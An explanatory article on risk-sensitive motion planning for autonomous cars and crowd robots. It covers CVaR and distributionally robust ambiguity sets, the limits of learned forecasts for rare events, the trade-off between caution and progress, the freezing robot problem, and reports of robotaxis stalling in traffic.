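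Very rare dangers remain hard to sample on any hardware. If a future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, even 10,000 ordinary samples have only about a 10% chance of including it. Importance sampling or tilted forecasts can make such a future appear more often, but only if the predictor can generate it at all.

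## Whether caution learned from old behaviour covers new behaviour

Even a vehicle with unlimited computing time depends on forecasts learned from past pedestrians. In *RAP*'s simulation, CVaR and tilted forecasts both gave some protection when pedestrians walked 25% slower than in training. This has a mathematical explanation, which also shows when the protection fails.

### CVaR as a worst case

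CVaR at σ = 0.95 is the average cost of the worst 5% of futures. It is also the highest average cost an opponent could give a plan by changing the forecast probabilities, if the opponent can't make any future more than 20 times as likely as the predictor did. The opponent's best strategy is to multiply the probabilities of the most costly futures by 20, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities add up to 100%. Those futures originally had a total probability of 5%, so their average cost is the CVaR.

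The same argument works at any risk level, with a limit of 1/(1 − σ) in place of 20. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses this *dual form* of CVaR. If p is the predictor's distribution over futures y, and q is any alternative distribution, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\sigma(C)=\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(y)\le\frac{p(y)}{1-\sigma}\ \text{ for every } y$$

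The distributions that satisfy the limit form CVaR's ambiguity set. In the earlier example with ten forecasts, the limit at σ = 0.8 is 5, so the opponent can raise the probabilities of the two worst forecasts from 10% to 50% each. This gives the same CVaR of 5.

A planner that uses CVaR therefore allows for every population of pedestrians in this set, without needing to identify which one it will encounter. But Akella and colleagues point out that a future with zero probability in the original forecasts has zero probability throughout the set, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. So no choice of σ can make up for behaviour the forecasts leave out.

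### A slower population in numbers

Suppose walking speeds in the training data follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the predictor has learned this curve perfectly. The test pedestrians are 25% slower on average, with a mean of 1.05 m/s and the same standard deviation.

A speed of 0.88 m/s is 20 times as likely among test pedestrians as in training, and the ratio is higher at lower speeds. About a fifth of the test pedestrians walk slower than 0.88 m/s, compared with 0.5% in training. At σ = 0.95, the ambiguity set allows that share to rise from 0.5% to only about 9%, so the test population is outside the set.

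CVaR can still cover these pedestrians. Suppose a plan's cost rises linearly as the pedestrian's speed falls. The slowest 5% of pedestrians in training average about 0.99 m/s, so the planner plans for that speed, which is slightly below the test pedestrians' average. If the test average fell to 0.7 m/s, the planner would underestimate the danger.

The result also depends on the cost function. The table compares CVaR at σ = 0.95, calculated from the training speeds, with the average cost among the new pedestrians. CVaR covers the new pedestrians if it is at least as high as their average cost.

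| Cost of the plan | CVaR from training speeds | Average cost, test mean 1.05 m/s | Average cost, test mean 0.7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 minus the walking speed | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1 if slower than 1.1 m/s, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 1 if slower than 0.88 m/s, otherwise 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 1 if faster than 1.75 m/s, otherwise 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When pedestrians walking at 1.1 m/s or slower are in danger, CVaR covers even the slowest population. Almost 7% of the training pedestrians were that slow, enough to fill the whole tail and put CVaR at its maximum. When the threshold is 0.88 m/s, too few training pedestrians were slow enough to affect the tail much, and CVaR is less than half the true loss when pedestrians slow by 25%. When only fast walkers are in danger, the planner guards against pedestrians it will hardly ever meet.

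Whether a population is inside the ambiguity set is therefore a poor guide to whether the planner is safe. Membership is also a very strict test. Even a slowdown from 1.4 to 1.39 m/s puts the new bell curve outside the set, because the ratio between the two curves has no upper limit, even though it exceeds 20 only for people walking backwards at more than 10 m/s.

Raising σ can cover slower test pedestrians, but the σ required soon gets very close to 1. With the straight-line cost, a σ of 0.9 is enough for a test mean of 1.05 m/s, while a mean of 0.7 m/s requires about 0.9994. CVaR then averages over the slowest 1 in 1,700 training pedestrians, so the predictor must have accurately learned how such rare people walk.

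### When the forecasts come from a network

If a predictor can identify a slow walker from their track, the planner needs little extra caution. But a network may forecast wrongly from a track unlike those it trained on, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that its forecasts become less certain for such tracks.

Overconfidence weakens CVaR directly. If the network forecast a mean of 1.4 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s instead of 0.2, the slowest 5% would average 1.19 m/s, and CVaR would no longer cover the 25% slowdown under the straight-line cost. A planner that uses CVaR is therefore least cautious when the predicted spread is narrowest, even if the prediction is wrong.

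RAP has the same weakness, and its second encoder also has to interpret the unfamiliar track. Nishimura and colleagues make the average cost of the tilted forecasts equal the worst average cost over CVaR's ambiguity set, but they say it is generally hard to verify that the tilted distribution belongs to that set. In the ten-forecast example it falls outside the set, because the smallest sufficient change, measured by KL divergence, makes the worst outcome about six times as likely, and CVaR at σ = 0.8 allows at most five times. This doesn't matter for the plan used to tilt the forecasts, because a risk-neutral planner uses only their average cost.

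It can matter for other plans. With the straight-line cost and the training speeds above, the smallest change, as measured by KL divergence, produces another bell curve, with a mean of 0.99 m/s and the original standard deviation. These forecasts closely resemble the test pedestrians. About 30% of them are slower than 0.88 m/s, so a planner using them would also detect the risk in a plan that is dangerous only below that speed, a risk that CVaR underestimates. But as in the earlier example of steering behind a slow pedestrian, the planner would underestimate the opposite danger. The forecasts therefore protect only against unfamiliar behaviour that resembles the danger they were tilted towards.

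The slowdown test in *RAP* was probably fairly easy. Nishimura and colleagues kept the training data's mix of slow and fast walking and reduced only the average speed, so the predictor had already been trained on slow walkers. They warn that the method might be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophic events.

### Sets that allow unseen behaviour

Other risk measures have different ambiguity sets. *Entropic value-at-risk* is the worst average cost over all distributions whose KL divergence from the forecasts is at most log(1/(1 − σ)), or about 3.0 at σ = 0.95. *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* applies this measure to planning among randomly moving obstacles. In the speed example, the KL divergence is about 1.5 for a test mean of 1.05 m/s, so the measure covers the slower population whatever the cost function. For a mean of 0.7 m/s it is 6.1, so that population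 is outside the set. The KL divergence is infinite if the new pedestrians do anything the forecasts gave zero probability, so this set excludes such behaviour too.

A *Wasserstein* ambiguity set can include behaviour that never appeared in training, because it contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the training distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of walking speed is the smallest average change in speed that turns one into the other. Turning the training speeds into the test speeds means changing everyone's speed by 0.35 m/s, so the distance is 0.35 m/s. If nobody in training walked more slowly than 1.2 m/s, CVaR's set couldn't include anyone walking at 1.1 m/s, but a Wasserstein set with a radius of 0.1 m/s could.

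Hakobyan and Yang (2020) combine the two ideas in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Collision Avoidance Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*. They measure how far the vehicle would intrude into an obstacle's space, and their planner keeps the CVaR of that intrusion below a limit for every distribution in the Wasserstein set.

In one simulation, a car travelling at 5 m/s had to pass two randomly moving obstacles using only ten samples of how each might move. A CVaR planner that treated the samples as the true distribution broke its safety limit. The robust planner, which allows for distributions within a set radius of the samples, got past both obstacles at every radius tested, from 0.0005 to 0.002 m. Such small radii can have an effect because the whole permitted shift can fall on the worst 5% of outcomes, which raises CVaR at σ = 0.95 by up to 20 times the radius, or 1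 to 4 cm here.

The samples came from the same distribution as the obstacles' real movements, so this simulation tested whether the planner could cope with too little data. Covering a change in behaviour would require a much larger radius. If the obstacles had been pedestrians who slowed from 1.4 to 1.05 m/s, their positions one second ahead would have shifted by 0.35 m, 175 times the largest radius tested. The planner also took between 114 and 227 seconds to compute 4 seconds of driving.

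A set that allows unseen behaviour can also allow implausible behaviour. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026), which is about capacity planning, points out that a limit on Wasserstein distance doesn't directly limit how much more likely a rare event can become. In one of its examples, planning for the worst distribution in the set raised the extra capacity from 0.5 to 1.5. It proposes limiting the KL divergence as well. For a car, the equivalent problem would be braking for pedestrians who might suddenly leap into the road.

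Developers also have to decide how to measure the distance between two outcomes. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that this choice determines which outcomes count as close. Under ordinary distance, a one-metre step along the pavement counts the same as a one-metre step off the kerb, though only the second puts the pedestrian in the road.

### How developers choose the radius

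One approach uses a formula to choose a radius large enough to include the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses such a bound for a vehicle's surroundings and adds a separate allowance for errors in the vehicle's own motion. Hakobyan and Yang warn that the formula's radius is often far too cautious.

They suggest two alternatives. In *bootstrapping*, developers repeatedly draw new samples from the recorded ones and measure how much the distribution varies. In *cross-validation*, they try several radii and check each on data they held back. The result can be very sensitive to the radius. In Hakobyan and Yang's tests with ten samples, the planner met its safety limit with a probability of 49% at a radius of 0.001 and 100% at 0.00125. With 100 samples, 0.001 was enough.

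These methods measure how well the samples represent the old behaviour. As developers collect more data on the same streets, the recommended radius shrinks towards zero, even though the new pedestrians behave no more like the old ones. To cover a shift in behaviour, developers need a separate estimate of how large the shift could be.

That estimate also determines how much of a safety guarantee still holds. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) predicts a region that should contain a moving system's path, with a buffer around the sampled paths. After a shift, the permitted probability of leaving the region increases by an amount that depends on the Wasserstein radius, which limits the average shift, divided by the size of the buffer. For example, an average shift of 0.05 m can push at most 10% of paths through a 0.5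 m buffer, because moving 10% of paths by 0.5 m already produces that average. A pedestrian who slows from 1.4 to 1.05 m/s is 1.05 m behind the forecast after three seconds. If every pedestrian slowed this much, the average shift would exceed a one-metre buffer, and the guarantee would no longer limit how many paths could leave the region.

### A test with changed behaviour

In *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information*, Rahaman, Kumari and Hota (2025) tested a robust planner against behaviour that differed from its data. They replaced Wasserstein distance with *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares distributions by how similar their samples are. Like a Wasserstein set, an MMD set can include behaviour that never appeared in the data. Their planner also recomputes the centre of the set for each plan, because other road users may respond to what the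 car does.

The forecasts came from simulations in which other vehicles tried to avoid the car. The planner was then tested with three kinds of vehicle, which either avoided the car, ignored it, or tried to provoke a collision by changing speed twice as much as the car did. Each combination of planner, behaviour and scene was run 25 times.

A planner that assumed constant velocity came close to the minimum safe distance. One that used the learned forecasts without an ambiguity set kept slightly farther away. The robust planner, which used an ambiguity set, kept farther away still, and the distance grew with the set's radius. The results suggest that an ambiguity set can cover a real change in behaviour, but the tests were small and didn't include pedestrians. The robust planner also took much longer to compute.

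The measured distances between behaviours show why the radius is hard to choose. The MMD between two sets of runs with the same behaviour was at most 0.0006. It was 0.62 between vehicles that avoided the car and vehicles that ignored it, and 1.67 between avoiding and hostile vehicles. MMD can't exceed about 1.41 with a standard kernel of the type used, so these figures are probably squared distances. Even if we take square roots, the different behaviours are more than 30 times as far apart as two sets of runs with the same behaviour.

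Rahaman and colleagues adopted a bootstrap procedure for setting the radius, but they also tested a wide range of values. They could tell that most of these values were comparable to the shifts because they had simulated the new behaviours themselves. A developer with data only on the old behaviour cannot check this. The theoretical formula does not solve the problem, because with eight samples and 95% confidence it gives a radius of about 1.2 on a scale that ends at about 1.4, so the set would allow almost anything. Conformal margins, like those on Li and colleagues' crowd robot, do not require guessing the size of a shift in advance, but they adjust only after the forecasts have started to go wrong.

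### When the tails are wrong

Most of these methods assume that the forecasts describe the old behaviour reasonably well. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that learned forecasts aren't accurate enough for the level of safety a car needs, even when behaviour hasn't changed.

If a planner allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of a safety violation in every ten seconds of driving, a violation will happen about every three hours. Human drivers do better than 1 in 10 million, so Cheng and colleagues ask for 1 in 100 million, or about one violation in 30 years of continuous driving. The strictest level they found in earlier planning research was 1 in 1,000.

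They then tested several kinds of forecast on drone recordings of cars on German highways, under conditions that favoured the forecasts. Every test trajectory had close matches in the training data, the forecasts were given the lane each driver would end up in, and only errors in the next two seconds counted. Bell curves described the drivers well for events as rare as about 1 in 100 but became very inaccurate beyond that, and combining up to four bell curves didn't help. A method that learned the boundaries directly from the data, without assuming a bell curve, worked well only for events more common than about 1 in 10. The forecasts often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude, whereas CVaR at σ = 0.95 allows for errors of up to a factor of 20.

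More data improves the forecasts slowly. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, making the forecasts reliable for events half as likely took about twice as much data. At that rate, making them reliable for events with a 1 in 100 million chance would take trillions of kilometres of driving, thousands of times more than the 200 million-plus miles Waymo's fleet had driven by 2026. Cheng and colleagues cite a learning-theory result suggesting that no other method of setting such boundaries would need fundamentally less data.

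A wrong forecast doesn't always cause a collision. A pedestrian who leaves the predicted region may move away from the car, or the car may still have time to brake. The forecasts can therefore be less reliable than the whole system has to be. But these chances of avoiding a collision would have to make up for a 100,000-fold difference between the 1 in 1,000 of earlier research and the 1 in 100 million that Cheng and colleagues ask for.

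*Integrating Predictive Motion Uncertainties with Distributionally Robust Risk-Aware Control* (Ryu and Mehr, 2024) addresses inaccurate forecasts with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution with the same mean and covariance (a measure of spread in each direction) as the forecasts, whatever the shape of its tail. This also avoids having to choose a radius for the set, which Ryu and Mehr say is hard to do in advance. In one dimension, keeping the collision probability below 5% then requires a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with about 2 for a bell curve.

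The wider margin can absorb some changes in behaviour, even though a change in the mean puts the new population outside the set. In the speed example, the margin would extend from 1.4 m/s down to about 0.5 m/s. If the mean speed were 1.05 m/s, only 0.3% of pedestrians would walk more slowly than the margin covers. If it were 0.7 m/s, 17% would, well above the 5% limit.

Ryu and Mehr ran a simulated robot among recorded pedestrians 300 times in each of two scenes. With a 5% limit on the collision probability, the robot avoided collisions in 100% of runs in one scene and 99.7% in the other. The 2020 crowd robot, with its risk setting at zero, avoided them in 99.3% of runs in both scenes, only one or two fewer runs per scene. Ryu and Mehr didn't deliberately change how people walked, so these results are weak evidence of how either robot would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

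Their method can't provide the level of safety that Cheng and colleagues ask for. At 1 in 100 million, the margin would be 10,000 standard deviations. If the forecast of a pedestrian's position had a standard deviation of 20 cm, the car would have to stay 2 km away.

Cheng and colleagues propose relying partly on rules that people are assumed to follow, such as that a driver won't pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Such rules exclude the most extreme behaviour without the need to estimate its probability precisely. But the guarantee holds only as long as people follow the rules, and the software in the Tempe crash failed partly because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

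## What extra caution costs in progress

Higher risk levels, wider margins and larger ambiguity sets protect pedestrians partly by making the vehicle slow down more often. A safety score alone can't show whether the protection is worth the delay, because a vehicle that hardly moves can score well.

In the crowd-robot study by Yao and colleagues, one comparison robot followed simple rules that pushed it away from people and pulled it towards its goal. Among people who followed a different avoidance rule, it collided in 6.7% of runs, slightly less often than the learned system CrowdNav++, at 7.5%. But it ran out of time in 81% of runs and reached its goal in only 12%, compared with 92% for CrowdNav++.

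### A slowdown in numbers

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who has a 5% chance of ending up in its path. Keeping speed has a cost of 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't. Slowing down removes the danger but always costs 0.2 in lost progress. (These numbers are invented.)

A risk-neutral planner keeps its speed because the average penalty for doing so is 0.05, compared with 0.2 for slowing down. At σ = 0.95, the planner counts only the dangerous 5% of cases, so the penalty for keeping speed rises to 1 and the planner slows down every time. In 19 of 20 cases, the pedestrian would have stayed clear anyway.

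| Risk level σ | Score for keeping speed | Decision | Slows down if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Keep speed | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | Keep speed | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | Either | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | Slow down | 2% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | Slow down | 1% |

If the forecasts are right, the planner's cost function gives a total cost of 50 for keeping speed over 1,000 such encounters and 200 for slowing down. If pedestrians change and the danger rises to 30%, the total for keeping speed rises to 300, while the total for slowing down stays at 200. In this example, the extra caution lowers the total cost only if the danger is more than four times as common as forecast.

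If a cost of 1 means hitting someone, a cost of 0.2 for slowing down makes five slowdowns as bad as a collision, which hardly anyone would accept. Multiplying the cost of the danger by four would make a risk-neutral planner slow down when the chance of danger exceeds 5%, as σ = 0.75 does in this example. A high risk level can therefore hide a badly chosen cost function. It seems better to settle the costs first and then use σ to allow for doubt about the forecasts.

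### Choosing the risk level

To choose a setting, a developer can run the planner through the same scenarios at several risk levels and plot collisions against travel time. The developer can then drop any setting that is both slower and less safe than another. The remaining points show how much travel time each further reduction in collisions adds, and the developer can pick the fastest setting that meets a fixed safety limit.

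Yao and colleagues published the data for such a curve. Their robot has no σ, but training it with a looser limit on intrusions into people's margins makes it bolder. They tested five limits in 1,250 runs each.

| Intrusion limit | Runs with a collision | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35 | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 38 | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 68 | 13.6 s |
| 1.0 | 71 | 13.5 s |
| 1.2 | 78 | 13.0 s |

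They recommend the lowest limit at which training still works. In their results, 0.6 looks at least as good, since it saves 2.4 seconds per run and adds only three collisions than that limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about as much time again but adds 30 collisions. All five policies came from a single training seed, so retraining might change these results.

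The curve also shows that the full method loses most of its safety advantage when it moves nearly as fast as a plain learned policy without margins. In the familiar crowd, the full method took 17.5 seconds and collided in 2.9% of runs, while the plain policy took 12.9 seconds and collided in 7.3%. At the loosest limit, the full method was almost as fast as the plain policy and collided in 6.2% of runs. Nobody tested whether the plain policy would also become much safer if it slowed down.

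How much progress the vehicle loses through extra caution depends heavily on who is in the crowd. The next table compares the full method with the plain policy in each of the four crowds.

| Crowd | Extra time per run | Fewer collisions per 100 runs | Extra time per collision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.7 s | 4.4 | 106 s |
| Different avoidance rule | 5.8 s | 3.3 | 178 s |
| Rushing people | 5.0 s | 13.1 | 38 s |
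| Groups | 5.3 s | 23.2 | 23 s |

The robot took about five seconds longer per run in every setting, but the extra caution prevented far more collisions when people rushed or walked in groups. A developer who plots the curve only for familiar pedestrians will therefore undervalue caution. The figures in the last column are rough because the times include only successful runs.

### The freezing robot problem

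Too much caution stops a robot from making progress. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the *freezing robot problem*, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose four people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 6 m wide. Each person is 0.5 m wide and they are evenly spaced, leaving five gaps of 0.8 m. The robot is also 0.5 m wide. With a margin of 10 cm around each person, every gap is still at least 0.6 m wide and the robot can pass. With a margin of 35 cm, even the widest gaps, beside the walls, shrink to 0.45 m and the robot cannot pass.

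Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's future path exactly. The proof treats those paths as fixed, so the robot has to fit through whatever space they leave. As more people enter the same area, that space runs out and even the best path keeps getting worse. A better predictor would allow smaller margins, but it might not prevent this kind of freezing.

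People get through crowds because they make room for each other. In the corridor, if the two people in the middle each moved 25 cm outwards, the gap between them would widen to 1.3 m, enough for the robot even with the larger margin. A predictor that forecasts each person's movement separately can't predict this. Nishimura and colleagues acknowledge that RAP's separate forecasts are too pessimistic for the same reason.

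Trautman's solution forecasts the people and the robot together. It starts with a separate forecast for each of them, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

$$1-\alpha\, e^{-d^{2}/(2h^{2})}$$

Here d is the distance between the two, α (from 0 to 1) sets how strongly they avoid each other, and h sets how much room they keep. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 1 − α if they would collide. In the most probable combinations, everyone, including the robot, bends their path a little. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will give way to whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

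He tested the idea in 488 runs in a crowded dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. At close to one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing is therefore a safety problem as well as a delay. In one run, a robot that expected no cooperation swerved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

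Relying on cooperation is dangerous when behaviour changes, as it was for the crowd robot that had learned to expect people to step aside. Trautman's planner has some protection against this because it keeps updating its forecasts. As the robot gets closer to someone who isn't yielding, its observations outweigh the assumption that the person will yield, and it goes around them. A slow robot has time to do that, but a car may not.

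### A policy that keeps moving

In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) tried to keep a robot from freezing without explicitly modelling cooperation. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated 3 m by 3 m square with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre.

The first change is to the policy's inputs. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the nearest pedestrians, sorted by distance, in a fixed number of slots, plus a few summary figures about the whole crowd. A cap on the number of filled slots keeps the unused ones at a constant value, so a larger crowd doesn't activate inputs that were always blank in training.

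The second change is to the reward. In a packed crowd almost every move brings the robot closer to somebody, so penalties for closeness can add up until standing still looks best. Zhang and colleagues give each situation a value

$$\Phi=-w\,d_{\text{goal}}-\eta(n)\,C$$

where d is the distance to the goal, w is its weight, C adds up the penalties for being too close to people, and n is the number of people nearby. The factor η(n) shrinks as n grows, which keeps the penalties from drowning out progress. At each step the robot earns a bonus if Φ rises and loses reward if it falls, in addition to the ordinary rewards and collision penalties.

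The table shows the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without touching anyone. ORCA is an established rule-based method that looks for a velocity that avoids everyone, assuming they share the effort of avoiding collisions. SARL is an earlier learned system.

| System | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full method | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
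| Without the new reward | 95.8% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 88.0% | 79.6% |
| Without the cap on slots | 96.2% | 94.8% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 16.6% | 9.8% |

The full method spent less than 1% of its time nearly stationary and reached the goal in over 98% of runs at every density. ORCA froze more as the crowd grew, even though it knew everyone's exact position and speed. But at the highest density, the robot using the full method still hit someone in more than one run in ten.

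Most of its robustness came from the cap. Without it, the success rate collapsed as soon as crowds were larger than those in training, even though the pedestrians followed the same rules. The new reward made no clear difference in crowds of the sizes used in training, and raised the success rate by about seven points with 21 people. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of more than 60 points over earlier learning methods, but a recurrent network given the same kind of input reached 74.8% with 21 people, less than 12 points behind.

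The experiment varies the number of people but not their behaviour. It also measures progress only by whether the robot arrives within 100 steps and how often it stands still, so a robot that took long detours could score as well as one that took a direct route.

### The measured price of each approach

RAP's *tracking cost*, which penalises departures from a steady 14 m/s, comes closest to measuring how much progress the car loses when the predictor is cautious. At risk levels of 0.8 and 0.95, Nishimura and colleagues found that this cost was slightly higher with tilted forecasts than with CVaR in the planner. With fewer than 16 samples, the CVaR planner kept closer to its target speed, but only because it underestimated the danger.

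These tracking costs come from the test with familiar pedestrians. Nishimura and colleagues report only the danger cost for the 25% slowdown. The small lead of tilted forecasts with 64 samples could therefore be due to the car driving more slowly.

In the replayed-traffic test by Canevaro and colleagues, the cautious rule-based planner PDM-Closed caused collisions as often as the learned policy CaRL but made much less progress. It therefore had about 1.7 times as many collisions as CaRL relative to the distance covered.

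When the other cars reacted, PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions in 90.1% of scenarios and made 53% of the human driver's progress. CaRL avoided them in 84.4% of scenarios and made 84% of the human driver's progress. CaRL therefore had almost six more collisions per 100 scenarios, though the two were about equally safe relative to distance. In the version of the test where the other cars did not react, CaRL made more progress without more collisions.

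| Comparison | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| RAP against CVaR in the planner, familiar pedestrians | Lower danger cost below 16 samples, little difference above | Slightly higher tracking cost |
| Crowd robot with margins against a plain policy | Collisions in 2.9% of runs against 7.3% | 17.5 s against 12.9 s |
| PDM-Closed against CaRL, replayed traffic | 89.25% without an at-fault collision for both | 50% against 83% of the human driver's |

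The approaches should not be ranked from this table, because a tracking penalty, a time in seconds and a share of a human driver's distance have no common unit, and the tasks range from one pedestrian on a straight road to whole city scenes. The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate the effect of caution. PDM-Closed and CaRL differ in almost everything, and some of PDM-Closed's lost progress has little to do with pedestrians. Canevaro and colleagues show a scene in which most planners failed to pass parked vehicles because that meant using the opposite lane. A fair ranking would require testing every approach in the same scenes at several levels of caution, with both familiar and changed pedestrian behavior, and comparing collisions at equal travel times.

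### Overcautious stops on real roads

People often complain about driverless cars that stop for no clear reason, but there is very little data on the problem. No published study appears to show how often they stop unnecessarily for pedestrians or how much this delays other traffic.

In March 2026, FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* described Waymo cars repeatedly getting stuck while turning right at one junction in the Los Angeles area, forcing drivers behind them to merge into other lanes. Pedestrians on the crossing, the kerb, the signal timing or a software fault could have caused this, and FOX 11 had no explanation from Waymo. Hively's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) mentions sudden stops among the problems some robotaxi passengers have experienced, but this doesn't establish how common they are.

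*Driverless cars don't need to be in a crash* (Haddad, 2026), a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, describes something closer to the freezing robot problem, though with drivers instead of pedestrians. Haddad lives among narrow streets where parked cars often leave a single lane, and people use hand signals to settle who should pull over or back up. He writes that Waymo cars stall there, and human drivers have to turn round and take a longer route. He worries about blocked emergency vehicles and asks for data on how often it happens.

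Such data would be harder to interpret than it sounds, because a pedestrian who was content to wait may cross once the car has stopped, making an unnecessary stop look necessary in the log. Operators could at least count the stops after which nobody entered the road and measure the delay to everyone behind. If five cars are queuing behind the automated car, an eight-second stop delays the six cars by a total of 48 seconds, but a planner that penalises only its own lost progress counts just eight of them.
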